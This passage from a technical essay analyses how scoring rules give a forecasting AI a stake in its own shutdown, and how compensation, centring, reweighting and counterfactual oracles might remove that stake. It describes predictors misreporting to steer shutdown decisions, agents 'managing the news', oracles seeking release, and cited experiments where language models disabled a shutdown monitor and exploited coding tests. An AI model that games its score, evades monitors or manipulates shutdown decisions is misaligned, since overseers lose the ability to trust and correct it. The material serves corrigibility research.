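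Under the Brier loss, the bound by Oesterheld and colleagues also gives this product as the upper limit on the error. Their simulations of yes-or-no forecasts varied the strength of the influence and the position of the fixed point. For strengths up to 0.5, the largest error matched the limit, which is half the strength when error is measured in probability. An influence of 0.2 can therefore produce an error of up to 10 percentage points. At higher strengths the largest error shrank, because the event's probability then follows the report so closely that most reports come nearly true. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated forms of influence, the largest error usually fell short of the limit.

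*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies forecasts that pull an event's probability towards the forecast value, as a forecast of inflation may do. If the probability moves a quarter of the way from 0.2 towards the report, Chan's formula for the quadratic score gives a best report of 0.05. This predictor understates the risk, whereas the plant's predictor exaggerates it because high forecasts lead to precautions. In both cases the misreport makes the event less likely and so more predictable.

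Chan also adds audits, which impose a penalty proportional to the square of the misreport. A large enough penalty brings the best report as close to honesty as desired, but the best report is exactly honest only if the probability is one half, because the expected audit penalty is also flat at the honest report. Honesty would be optimal if the predictor received a constant reward and only the audit penalty depended on its report. But the auditor must know something about the true probability, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

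### What a different scoring rule can do

The exponential scoring rules that Oesterheld and colleagues use to shrink the error in yes-or-no forecasts penalize the same error very differently at different probabilities. To keep the error within 0.01 when the influence is 0.19, as in the gradual version of the leak example, an exponential rule has to weight accuracy about 24 times as heavily near 2/3 as near 1/2. A model trained on it might learn to forecast well only at probabilities where errors are penalized heavily. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees such a bound has this problem.

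Even that option is unavailable when there are three or more outcomes. If the possible outcomes at the plant are no leak, a small leak and a large leak, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When the influence is weak, the smallest error any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to its strength.

Boeken and colleagues propose scoring an estimate of the inaccuracy alone, without the unpredictability of the event. In the leak example, the inaccuracy term is zero for a report of 0.2 and 0.084 for a report of 0.3, so honesty is best. Under the Brier loss, separating the two terms requires two independent outcomes. If two identical pumps receive the same forecast and treatment, and their outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂ are independent, the product (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) has expected value (*p* − *f*(*p*))². Scoring with this product gives the predictor no reason to prefer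 one fixed point over another, even when the question is about its own shutdown. But the plant needs two comparable outcomes for every forecast, and a rare event such as a shutdown may not provide them.

Oesterheld and colleagues call a report performatively stable if it is the best report for the probability that it produces. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. A data team can look for a fixed point without finding the lowest loss, by repeatedly updating the forecast to match the leak rate that followed the previous one. Under the gradual stopping rule, a forecast that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.162, then 0.169, and settles at 0.168. Stopped gradients likewise treat the event's probability as fixed during each update. Some cases have no fixed point. With a threshold of 0.3 and a leak probability of 0.35, for example, the forecast alternates between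 0.35 and 0.01 forever.

### Asking what will happen if the system continues

The engineer could avoid the circularity by asking separately how likely a leak is if the system keeps running and how likely it is if the inspectors take over. The correct answers are 0.2 and 0.01, whatever the predictor reports, because the report affects leaks only through the engineer's decision. Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts also solve their Covid-19 example, where the correct forecasts are many cases without distancing and few with it.

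This requires the forecast to influence the event only through the shutdown decision. If an alarming forecast also leads a mechanic to tighten the valves while the system keeps running, the probability of a leak given continued running still depends on the forecast. Hidden common causes of the decision and the leak also interfere. Suppose the engineer listens to the pump as well as reading the forecast. If he keeps the system running despite an alarming forecast, the pump probably sounded healthy, so the leak rate in such weeks differs from the rate in weeks when he keeps it running after a calm forecast.

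But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that an alarming forecast can still sway the engineer, even if the resulting decision leaves that forecast unscored. If the predictor answers both questions honestly, the engineer keeps the system running and the expected Brier loss is 0.16. If it reports 0.9 for a leak with the system running and 0.01 for a leak with inspectors, the engineer shuts it down. The data team can then score only the second answer, which is accurate and has an expected loss of about 0.01.

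In the original version of the example, exaggerating reduced the predictor's loss by 0.066, because the false figure still added to that loss. With two conditional forecasts, exaggerating reduces the loss by 0.150, because the false figure adds nothing to it. If the engineer asks only what will happen if the system continues, and a stopped week adds no loss, the reduction is the full 0.160.

### Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result

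This conflict isn't peculiar to the Brier loss, as Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010. Their result rests on four premises:

1. A single predictor forecasts the outcome of every available action and cares only about its own score.
2. The decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, with no element of chance.
3. Only the forecast for the chosen action receives a score.
4. The scoring rule is symmetric, so swapping the labels of the outcomes doesn't change the score.

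Under these premises, no scoring rule both makes honesty optimal and penalises every misreport about the action taken. With a symmetric proper rule, an honest forecast has its highest expected loss when success and failure are equally likely. The predictor can make one action look bad to ensure that it is scored on the other. It therefore has an incentive to favour the more predictable action, while the decision maker wants the one most likely to succeed.

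Hudson retells an example from Othman and Sandholm that applies to the choice between continuing and stopping. Suppose the plant has a 50% chance of meeting its weekly production target if the system keeps running and a 25% chance if it stops. If the predictor reports honestly, the engineer keeps the system running, and the predictor's expected logarithmic loss is 0.693. If it instead reports a 20% chance with the system running, the engineer stops the system, and the expected loss falls to 0.562. The misreport in the leak example made leaks rarer, but here it halves the plant's chance of meeting its target.

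The third premise is the hardest to avoid, because nobody can observe the same week both with and without the system. It also explains a more general result from Othman and Sandholm, who showed that no scoring rule can penalise every misreport, including those about rejected actions, if the decision never involves chance. Once an action is certain to be rejected, its forecast can change without affecting either the decision or the score. After a shutdown, a reported leak risk of 0.9 might stand for a true risk of 0.9 or 0.35. An engineer who would repair the system at the lower risk but scrap it at the higher one can't rely on the figure.

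Dropping the second premise removes this obstacle. Chen and Kash prove that if every action always has some chance of being taken, some scoring rule makes honesty the only best policy. The engineer would sometimes have to keep the system running despite an alarming forecast, and the score would have to account for the probability of each decision. Hudson instead drops the first premise and has several predictors compete.

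The fourth premise can fail too. Othman and Sandholm found an asymmetric rule that works when the decision maker picks the action most likely to succeed. It is equivalent to the Brier loss minus 1 for every success. An honest forecast of success with probability *q* then has an expected loss of −*q*², which is lower for actions more likely to succeed. In the production example, an honest recommendation to continue has an expected loss of −0.25, compared with about −0.06 for causing a shutdown. The same subtraction that could make a predictor seek its own shutdown makes it honest here, because it aligns the predictor's incentives with the engineer's goal. Hudson objects that this approach requires the designers to state their preferences over all outcomes, which is itself difficult.

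### When the predictor's stake matches the engineer's

The engineer uses a 0.3 threshold rather than choosing the action with the fewest leaks because running the system has other benefits. Chen and Kash allow the score to depend on the action taken, so the data team can set a separate loss for stopping. Suppose the predictor forecasts only what will happen if the system continues, and a stopped week receives a fixed loss of 0.21.

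Honesty is then optimal for every belief. A shutdown gives the predictor a loss of 0.21, which is 0.3 × 0.7, the expected loss of an honest predictor whose belief is exactly at the threshold. A predictor that believes the risk is 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.16 if it is honest, and causing a shutdown would raise this to 0.21. If it believes the risk is 0.5, an honest report leads to a shutdown and a loss of 0.21, while reporting just under 0.3 would keep the system running but raise the expected loss to about 0.29. This result follows from the Brier loss and passes the general test that Chen and Kash give for proper scoring rules in decision making.

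The predictor still has a stake in the shutdown, so this convention isn't shutdown-neutral. The predictor is honest because its stake always favours the decision the engineer would make with accurate information. That agreement can fail if the engineer raises the threshold to 0.4 and the data team keeps the old figure, because a predictor with a belief of 0.35 can then reduce its expected loss from about 0.23 to 0.21 by reporting 0.4. Thresholds above 0.5 also need an asymmetric scoring rule, because the loss from honest forecasts falls again as the risk approaches 1. If the system would make further forecasts after this one, their difficulty also affects the predictor's preference, so a single figure for stopping is no longer enough.

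### A medical parallel

When a patient remains in a coma after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, doctors forecast the chance of recovery. If the chance looks poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. The patient then dies, as forecast, but the death doesn't show what would have happened with continued treatment. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy and notes that doctors can't learn from such a forecast if it was wrong. The case resembles an interrupted prediction episode because the forecast goes unscored, but nothing here suggests that doctors shade their forecasts to improve a score.

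The problem affects much of the evidence on these forecasts. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) note in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* that most deaths after resuscitation follow withdrawal of treatment based on a poor prognosis. They therefore studied 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of the patients had a good outcome.

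Some warning signs were wrong. Of the 29 patients who were tested for pupil and corneal reflexes in the first week and went on to a good outcome, 5 lacked those reflexes, which counts as a sign of a poor prognosis. By the end of the second week, only 1 of 33 patients with a good outcome lacked them. No patient with two or more unfavourable signs within 14 days had a good outcome. Waiting and combining signs made the forecasts more reliable, at least for patients whose treatment continued.

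Those patients may differ from the ones whose treatment stopped. Goetze and colleagues took 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment and compared their test results with the main group's. The 39 patients' results resembled those of patients with poor outcomes, which makes it less likely that self-fulfilling forecasts explain the findings. But the comparison relies on the tests whose accuracy is in question, and Goetze and colleagues accept that they can't fully exclude the bias.

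Delaying the withdrawal of treatment occasionally reveals that a patient could recover, which no one would have learned if treatment had stopped sooner. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of decisions about patients with severe brain injuries, mentions documented cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation and the patients survived and recovered well. It also reports that the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding to withdraw treatment, because early forecasts are very uncertain.

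## Can compensating or reweighting interrupted episodes remove the stake?

A data team can correct the predictor's score after a shutdown, which leaves the engineer free to switch the predictor off. The team can compensate the predictor by entering the loss it would have received without the interruption, which requires a good estimate of that loss. Or it can reweight the record, counting scored forecasts more heavily to make up for unscored ones, which requires the exact probability of a shutdown. The plant examples and predictor formulas below are original derivations based on established theorems.

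### Compensating for what an interruption prevents

Orseau and Armstrong trace "compensatory rewards" to an earlier proposal by Armstrong, who meant them to remove the bias that a single interruption may introduce. If the designers of the warehouse robot gave it a reward of 1 for every trip outside they cut short, the average reward for a trip would be 1 instead of 0.5, and the robot would have no reason to stay indoors.

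The technique is older than that. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines guarding against a dangerous AI with explosives and a person holding the detonator. A capable AI would try to take control of the detonator, unless it valued being blown up exactly as much as not being blown up. Let *X* be a chance event that sets off the explosives. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to *X*, and call those where the explosives go off *E*₁ and the others *E*₀. If *u* is the AI's original utility and *U* is its average over a set of worlds, the new utility in the worlds of *E*₁ is

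*v* = *u* − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀).

The average of *v* over *E*₁ is then *U*(*E*₀), the same as if nothing had happened, so the AI no longer has an incentive to change how likely *X* is. The designers can make this change without understanding *u*.

A predictor's utility is the negative of its total loss. After a shutdown, that total includes only the losses so far, so Armstrong's correction adds the expected loss on the remaining forecasts. This expected loss is the neutral fill value, *c* = *R*, derived earlier for the two-forecast example.

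Armstrong recommends making *X* something like a quantum measurement, partly so that its probability stays constant. He warns that the formula may fail if the AI learns that *X* is certain, because the correction then requires the average utility of impossible worlds, which is zero divided by zero. An engineer who always shuts the system down when its forecast is above 0.4 creates this problem, because no week continues after such a forecast.

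### Which average to pay

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, allow the agent to influence the chance of shutdown. In their model, the agent takes an action *a*, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent receives its normal utility *U*_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives a utility *U*_S that favours shutting down, plus a correction

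*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] − E[*U*_S | press, *a*].

They prove that this agent won't give up any *U*_N just to change the chance of a button press. But the first term averages only over cases without a press, and the agent can improve that average by choosing which cases those are.

Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build a small mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. They call this managing the news.

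A predictor can exploit a badly chosen fill value in the same way. Suppose a sensor reading at noon shows whether the next day will be easy (expected loss 0.05) or hard (expected loss 0.25), and both are equally likely. The data team fills each gap with the average loss from weeks that the engineer didn't interrupt. If he never reacts to the reading, the predictor's expected loss is 0.15. If an alarming morning forecast makes him stop whenever the reading shows a hard day, only easy days remain in the average, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.05 whether he stops or not. Filling gaps with the average of the uninterrupted episodes has the same flaw as deleting the interrupted ones, because both give the same overall average.

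Conditioning the fill value on the noon reading fixes this. The fill value is then 0.25 after a bad reading and 0.05 after a good one, so the predictor expects a loss of 0.15 under any stopping rule. The correct fill value is the loss that would have followed *this* history if the engineer had left the system on. Soares and colleagues suggest a similar repair for their agent, using counterfactual instead of conditional reasoning, but leave the details to future work.

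Even a correct fill value at shutdown can leave a predictor with a stake in what happens earlier. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines shutdown in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine learns a person's goals by interacting with them. Under a naive form of indifference, the machine's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect on reaching the state where the button matters. But the machine may still have a reason to avoid that state.

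Suppose the engineer at the plant considers a shutdown only during a load test, and starts a test if the forecast is above 0.4. The remaining forecast has an expected loss of 0.25 during a test and 0.02 otherwise. With a fill value of 0.25, the predictor has no stake in the engineer's decision once the test is under way. But it can still gain by preventing the test, in which case the engineer never considers a shutdown. If it estimates the risk at 0.5, reporting 0.4 raises its expected loss on the current forecast by 0.01 and lowers its expected loss on the remaining one by 0.23.

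### Centring each loss

The data team can remove that stake too by subtracting a baseline from every loss as it enters the record. Let *q*ₜ be the probability of a fault on day *t*, given everything known when the forecast comes out, and let *p*ₜ be the forecast. The centred loss is

*D*ₜ = (*p*ₜ − *y*ₜ)² − *q*ₜ(1 − *q*ₜ).

The baseline is the expected loss of an honest forecast, so the expected value of *D*ₜ is (*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ)². Honest forecasts therefore have an expected centred loss of zero on both easy and hard days. If the baseline were instead the expected loss of the forecast the predictor actually made, every report would have an expected centred loss of zero, and the predictor would have no incentive to be accurate.

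The expected total when the engineer can stop at any time follows from the optional stopping theorem, a standard result in probability. Suppose a running total starts at zero and has an expected change of zero at every step, given the past. Its expected value is still zero when somebody stops it, provided that the stopping time has a fixed upper limit and the decision to stop uses only past information.

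The proof for an episode of *n* forecasts is short. Let *A*ₜ be 1 if day *t* gets a score and 0 if it doesn't. The total is *A*₁*D*₁ + … + *A*ₙ*D*ₙ. If the engineer settles *A*ₜ before the outcome of day *t*, the expected value of *A*ₜ*D*ₜ given the past is *A*ₜ times the expected value of *D*ₜ. For an honest predictor this is zero on every day. For any predictor, the expected total is

E[*A*₁(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + … + *A*ₙ(*p*ₙ − *q*ₙ)²],

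which can't be negative. No misreport can therefore beat honesty, even if the engineer reacts to the forecasts.

Suppose a pump has a 0.2 probability of failing on each of two days, and an engineer switches the system off if the pump survives the first day. An honest forecast of 0.2 has a centred loss of −0.12 if the pump survives the day and 0.48 if it fails. With probability 0.8, the episode ends after the first day with a total of −0.12. Otherwise, it continues from 0.48 and the second day adds zero on average, so the expected total is 0.8 × (−0.12) + 0.2 × 0.48 = 0. Under a plain sum of uncentred losses, the same stopping rule would reduce the expected loss from 0.32 to 0.19.

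Both conditions of the theorem matter:

- If half of all faults knock out the log, the outcome itself affects whether the day gets a score. An honest forecast of 0.2 then contributes 0.8 × (−0.12) + 0.1 × 0.48, or about −0.05, so the predictor gains from every such day.
- If an episode has no time limit, somebody could keep it running until the total first falls below zero. With a fault probability of 0.2 every day, this happens sooner or later with probability 1, so the final total is always negative. A weekly limit prevents this.

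Centring also leaves a tie between honest forecasting and causing a shutdown. If a shutdown prevents the data team from scoring the current forecast, a false alarm that is certain to cause a shutdown on Monday gives a total of exactly zero, which is also the expected total for a week of honest forecasts. A predictor with imperfect forecasts does better if it is shut down than if it continues. If its forecasts are always off by 0.1, each one adds an average penalty of 0.01, so a shutdown with four days to go avoids 0.04.

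If the baselines are fixed in advance, subtracting them from the scored losses gives the predictor the same incentives as using them to fill in the missing losses. The two totals differ by the sum of all the baselines, which the predictor can't change. Boutilier found that payments to experts with a stake in a decision can be shifted in a similar way. One scheme that keeps the experts honest pays them the difference between what they would have gained from their favourite decision and what they gained from the actual one. This pays more than necessary, because deducting their gain from the actual decision is the part that removes the motive to mislead.

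### Where the baseline can come from

A data team has to estimate the baseline, because if it knew *q*ₜ exactly it wouldn't need a predictor. The predictor's own forecast provides an estimate, since a report of *p* implies an expected loss of *p*(1 − *p*), but using it gives the predictor a reason to change its report.

Suppose the predictor believes that the probability of a fault is 0.7, and there is a 0.2 chance that an interruption prevents the data team from scoring the forecast. If the team enters *p*(1 − *p*) for an unscored forecast, the expected entry is

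0.8 × [(*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21] + 0.2 × *p*(1 − *p*).

This is lowest at *p* = 0.92 / 1.2, or about 0.767. The predictor gains by reporting more certainty than it has, because that lowers the fill value. The distortion grows with the chance of interruption, and once that chance reaches 0.375, the best report is 1.

Centring every loss on the stated uncertainty has the opposite effect, because the stated uncertainty is now a deduction. The expected centred loss for a belief *q* is

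2*p*² − (2*q* + 1)*p* + *q*,

which is lowest at *p* = *q*/2 + 1/4. The best report therefore lies halfway between the belief and one half. For a belief of 0.7 it is 0.6, and for a belief of 0.02 it is 0.26. Misreporting in this way also gives the predictor a stake in staying on. An honest forecast still has an expected centred loss of zero, but each shaded one has a negative expected loss, −0.02 at a belief of 0.7 and about −0.12 at a belief of 0.02.

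The baseline must therefore come from something the predictor can't influence. Yet the best-known indifference methods use the agent's own estimates. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study an agent whose reward changes from *R* to *R*′ partway through. At the change, the agent receives a corrective reward equal to the best value it could still have achieved under *R* minus the value it expects under *R*′. They prove that the agent then acts optimally for *R* before the change and for *R*′ afterwards.

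In their example, a robot's job is to hand out wristbands to adults at a concert, and it later earns rewards for selling drinks to anyone wearing one. Without a correction, it gives wristbands to everyone, because that earns an average of 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough. The corrective reward cancels what the robot stands to gain later from the extra wristbands, so it goes back to judging people by how old they look.

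Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that designers must calculate the compensation using the agent's model of the world, even if that model is wrong. Otherwise the compensation won't match what the agent expects to lose. This is a problem for a predictor, because the compensation has to match its beliefs, and the predictor can distort any statement of those beliefs that affects its score.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes one way to get an agent's expectations without relying on reports from the part that chooses its actions. The method lets the agent refuse an update or shutdown without penalty. For each action, it gives the agent a reward equal to the value the action would have had if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, before anything happens, and gives no weight to later rewards. Building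 the arm in the coin example wouldn't help, because the reward is based on what would follow a refusal. If the agent refused the shutdown, the coin would still land tails half the time and the average would still be 5.

The estimate comes from a critic, a second output of the same neural network that learns to predict future reward. Hudson argues that we can reasonably treat the critic's predictions as the agent's beliefs because both outputs draw on the same information and processing. But the critic is also a predictor, and Hudson acknowledges that training it for accuracy may lead it to steer the agent towards actions that are easier to predict. The suggested fix is to make two critics compete, so that each one's score depends on the other's.

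Hudson tested the method in small grid worlds and on three language models. He gave the language models coding tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to do so. When told they could disable the monitor, the models did so in 73% of cases. When their instructions described the transformed goal instead, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still exploited the tests about 90% of the time. This experiment changed only the instructions, so it shows that models can follow a goal with compensation built in when the instructions explain it, but it doesn't show what they would learn from training on compensated rewards.

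The two identical pumps described earlier provide a baseline without a model, because the expected value of (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²/2 is *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²/2 from the average of the two Brier losses gives (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂). This is a centred loss with an unbiased baseline, so it too gives a predictor that forecasts honestly no incentive to cause or avoid shutdown.

Any error in an estimated baseline leaves a stake of the same size. If the baseline is 0.02 too low on each of four remaining days, a shutdown lowers an honest predictor's expected loss by 0.08. Under the gradual stopping rule from the load-test week, where the chance of shutdown rises by 0.25 as the forecast goes from 0 to 1, this moves the best report by 0.01. Baselines for rare faults need the most care, because mistaking a probability of 0.1 for 0.2 changes the baseline by 0.07, while mistaking 0.5 for 0.4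 changes it by only 0.01.

### Weighting the forecasts that get a score

Reweighting avoids estimating the missing loss. If a forecast has probability *a* of getting a score, the data team divides its loss by *a* when it does and enters nothing when it doesn't. The expected entry is

*a* × (expected loss / *a*) + (1 − *a*) × 0 = expected loss.

In the two-forecast example, the system stays on with probability 1 − *p*, so multiplying the second loss by 1/(1 − *p*) cancels that probability. The second loss then contributes 0.25 in expectation for every first report below 1, and the best first report is the honest 0.4. The same weighting corrects the score of a single forecast that might go unscored because of its value, as when the engineer switches off the log along with the system.

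Over several days, the probabilities multiply. If *s*ᵢ is the chance of a shutdown before day *i* gets its score, given the history so far, the weight on day *t* is

1 / [(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₜ)].

Suppose four load-test days remain and the engineer stops the system with probability 0.2 each day. The weights are 1.25, 1.56, 1.95 and 2.44. On the last day, 41% of episodes get a score, but each of those scores counts 2.44 times, so the day still contributes 0.25 to the expected total. That total is 1.00, the same as without interruptions. If a forecast raised the daily chance of shutdown to 0.5, the weights would increase to compensate, and the total would still be 1.00.

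Survival analysis uses the same method, known as inverse probability of censoring weighting. If only a quarter of similar patients remain under observation after two years, the outcome of each one who remains counts four times, to represent her and three who dropped out. The Brier score for censored data, discussed earlier, uses such weights, and it failed when they ignored something that affected who dropped out. In the plant, the weights have to reflect everything that influences the engineer, including the forecast.

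Unlike centring, weighting can correct for gaps that depend on the outcome. If half of all faults disable the log, the data team can double the loss on each recorded fault. The predictor's best report is then the true fault probability of 0.2 instead of 0.11. To choose the right weight, the team has to know how often faults disable the log, which it can't learn from the log itself.

### Decisions that keep every option open

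Chen and colleagues use the same division to give experts in decision markets an incentive to forecast honestly. The experts forecast what would happen under each possible action, and the decision maker then picks an action at random, with probabilities that may depend on the forecasts. The score for the chosen action is an ordinary proper score divided by the probability of choosing it. Each expert's expected score is then the sum of the ordinary scores for all the actions, as though the decision maker had tried every one, so the expert has nothing to gain by influencing the choice.

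In the leak example with two conditional forecasts, the honest forecasts are 0.2 with the system running and 0.01 with inspectors. When the engineer used a fixed threshold, the predictor gained by reporting 0.9 instead of 0.2 for a running system. Now suppose the engineer follows his threshold with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1.

| Forecast with system running | Chance of running | Weight if running | Expected total |
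|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (honest) | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.170 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.660 |

The false figure is scored only one week in ten, but that score counts ten times, so the figure now adds its full inaccuracy of 0.49 to the expected total.

Chen and colleagues prove that in decision markets, too, honesty can be strictly the best policy only if every action always has some chance of being chosen. This also explains the tie under centring, where a predictor certain to be shut down lost nothing by lying. They also show that large weights are unavoidable, because under any differentiable rule that makes honesty strictly the best policy, the score must vary inversely with the probability of the action. If that probability can come arbitrarily close to zero, the decision maker's possible losses have no upper limit.

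They advise a decision maker to give the preferred action the highest probability that the budget allows. Here, the budget is the largest weight the data team can tolerate. If the team accepts weights of up to 20, the engineer must leave at least a 5% chance of doing the opposite of what he wants.

### What the weights cost

A 99% chance of shutdown gives a weight of 100. On a load-test day, the entry is 25 in one episode out of a hundred and 0 in the others. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is about 2.5. The data team would need around 62,000 episodes to estimate the average loss with a standard error of 0.01, compared with 625 if the chance of shutdown were 50%.

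Reweighting can't correct for a shutdown that is certain, because the missing forecasts never appear in the record. Suppose the predictor believes the risk is 0.4, the engineer shuts it down with probability equal to its report, and the remaining forecasts have an expected loss of 1.00. An honest report gives an expected total loss of 1.24, the lowest of any report below 1. A report of exactly 1 gives 0.60, because the remaining loss vanishes. Capping the weights creates the same problem, except that the expected total falls gradually as the report approaches 1. With a cap of 10, a report of 0.99 gives about 0.69.

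The engineer must therefore sometimes leave the system running when he wants it off. In an earlier paper on joint scoring rules, Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that they may not know the exact probabilities of their own decisions. Very small probabilities also require very large amounts of training data. These objections are strongest where shutdown is a safety measure, because leaving the system on may do the most harm in the weeks when the engineer most wants it off.

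A predictor regains a stake if it can change the true chance of shutdown without changing the recorded one. Suppose the recorded chance of staying on is always 0.6, while the true chance in the two-forecast example is 1 − *p*. The second forecast then contributes (1 − *p*) × 0.25 / 0.6 on average, and the best first report is 0.608. This is further from the honest 0.4 than the best report under an unweighted sum, 0.525. Testing the system with honest forecasts wouldn't reveal the error, because the recorded chance is correct when the report is 0.4.

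The engineer could prevent this by setting a shutdown probability and letting a random number generator decide, so that the recorded probability is the one actually used. But if an alarming forecast also leads a colleague to cut the power, the true chance of shutdown again differs from the recorded one.

### Combining a fill value with weights

Statisticians often combine the two corrections in what they call doubly robust estimates. The data team enters a fill value *c* for the second forecast in every episode. When the forecast gets a score, the team adds the difference between the actual loss and *c*, divided by the recorded chance of staying on. If the true chance is *a* and the recorded one is *â*, the expected entry is

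*c* + (*a* / *â*)(*R* − *c*).

This equals *R* if either the fill value or the recorded probability is right. The table gives the best first report in the two-forecast example, where the honest report is 0.4 and the neutral fill value is 0.25.

| Correction | Recorded chance correct | Recorded chance always 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fill value of 0.20 only | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Weights only | 0.400 | 0.608 |
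| Weights and a fill value of 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.442 |
| Weights and a fill value of 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

When the fill value and the shutdown probability are both wrong, the stake depends on the product of their errors, so an accurate fill value limits the effect of an inaccurate probability. But in this example, combining the fill value with weights is still slightly worse than using the imperfect fill value alone. If the data team can't trust its record of how likely each shutdown was, adding weights may make the result worse.

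## Do unread forecasts or competing predictors remove the stake?

Two other designs don't require an estimate of the missing loss or the exact chance of a shutdown. The data team can score only forecasts nobody has read, so no scored forecast can have swayed the engineer. Or it can score each predictor against a rival that faces the same questions and shutdowns. The plant examples below are also original calculations.

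### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call the first design a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. They were concerned that the system might escape. They assume that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that release would earn it the maximum reward. Shutting the system down after every answer, before anyone reads the answer, removes that reward but also any reason to answer well. They therefore add a rare event called an erasure, in which the answer stays hidden from everyone while an automated process waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and people then read the answer.

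For a predictor under the Brier loss, let *I* be 1 if the data team erases the forecast and 0 if it doesn't. The recorded loss is *I*(*p* − *y*)². If the chance of erasure is a fixed number *ε*, the expected loss is

*ε* × [(*p* − *q*ᴱ)² + *q*ᴱ(1 − *q*ᴱ)],

where *q*ᴱ is the probability of the event when nobody reads the forecast. Nobody can react to a forecast they haven't seen, so *q*ᴱ doesn't depend on *p*, and the best report is *q*ᴱ. When people do read the forecast, the predictor's loss is zero whatever they do next. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram of two parallel worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the second, so the system has no incentive to influence the first.

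In the coolant-leak example, the predictor gained by reporting 0.3 because that report brought in the inspectors. Suppose the data team now erases 5% of the weekly forecasts, and the engineer keeps the system running when he receives none. In an erased week, the leak probability is 0.2 whatever the predictor reports. The honest report of 0.2 then has an expected loss of 0.16, which is lower than the 0.17 for reporting 0.3.

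The design also works when any forecast would become inaccurate once people acted on it. If the probability of a leak with the system running is 0.35, the predictor reports 0.35, the engineer calls the inspectors, and the leak becomes unlikely. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that we want this when we ask about future risks, since a useful warning helps prevent what it predicts.

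However, the engineer's default action when no forecast arrives matters a great deal. If he calls the inspectors by default, *q*ᴱ is 0.01. In other weeks he would read a forecast of 0.01, keep the system running, and face a leak probability of 0.2. The data team has to choose the default action so that unread weeks match the situation the engineer wants to know about.

### Erasing whole episodes

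Erasing single forecasts isn't enough if the data team adds up losses over an episode. Suppose the team erases each forecast in the two-forecast example separately with probability *ε*. The engineer still stops the system with probability *p* if he reads the first forecast, but leaves it on if he doesn't. The expected total is

*ε* × [(*p* − 0.4)² + 0.24 + *ε* × 0.25 + (1 − *ε*)(1 − *p*) × 0.25].

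With *ε* at 0.05, the best first report is 0.519, close to the 0.525 under a plain sum. The predictor can still gain when the engineer reads the first report, because a shutdown prevents a second forecast that the team might have erased and scored.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule for several questions avoids this by using one erasure for all of them. If the team hides either both forecasts or neither, the engineer has seen neither forecast in the scored episodes, and the best first report is 0.4. Scoring each forecast as a separate episode also works, provided the predictor minimises only that episode's loss.

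That condition is substantial. A commenter on *problems with counterfactual oracles* objects that a capable system would know a near-identical copy of itself will soon face a similar question, and might try to help that copy. Others reply that it won't if it cares only about its current reward, but an erasure can't make the system care only about that.

Rare erasures also make the predictor more sensitive to any stake from outside the scored episode. Suppose a shutdown is worth 0.01 to it for such a reason, and the engineer again shuts it down with probability equal to its report. Under ordinary scoring, this moves the best report by 0.005. If only the erased 5% of forecasts are scored, the expected penalty for inaccuracy is a twentieth as large, and the best report moves by about 0.095. Dividing each erased forecast's loss by *ε* restores the full expected penalty but makes the recorded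 losses noisier.

### What unread forecasts cost

To illustrate one drawback, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Company number *i* earned 26 − *i* if nobody saw the forecast. If people did see it, the company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero in those episodes but not on published forecasts.

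Their formula implies that the mean squared error on published forecasts levels off at about 19, because each company earns 1.3 times what the network predicts. For the company in the example, a published forecast of 10.5 would come true, but this training never produces it. The experiment shows that the design sacrifices accuracy on published forecasts, but it hardly tests whether the design prevents manipulation, since such a simple network was unlikely to manipulate anyone.

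A similar gap would arise at a plant that relies on the predictor's warnings. If those warnings reduce the leak probability from 0.3 to 0.1, the predictor reports 0.3, because nobody gets a warning in an erased week. Anyone who takes this as the actual risk will overestimate it threefold.

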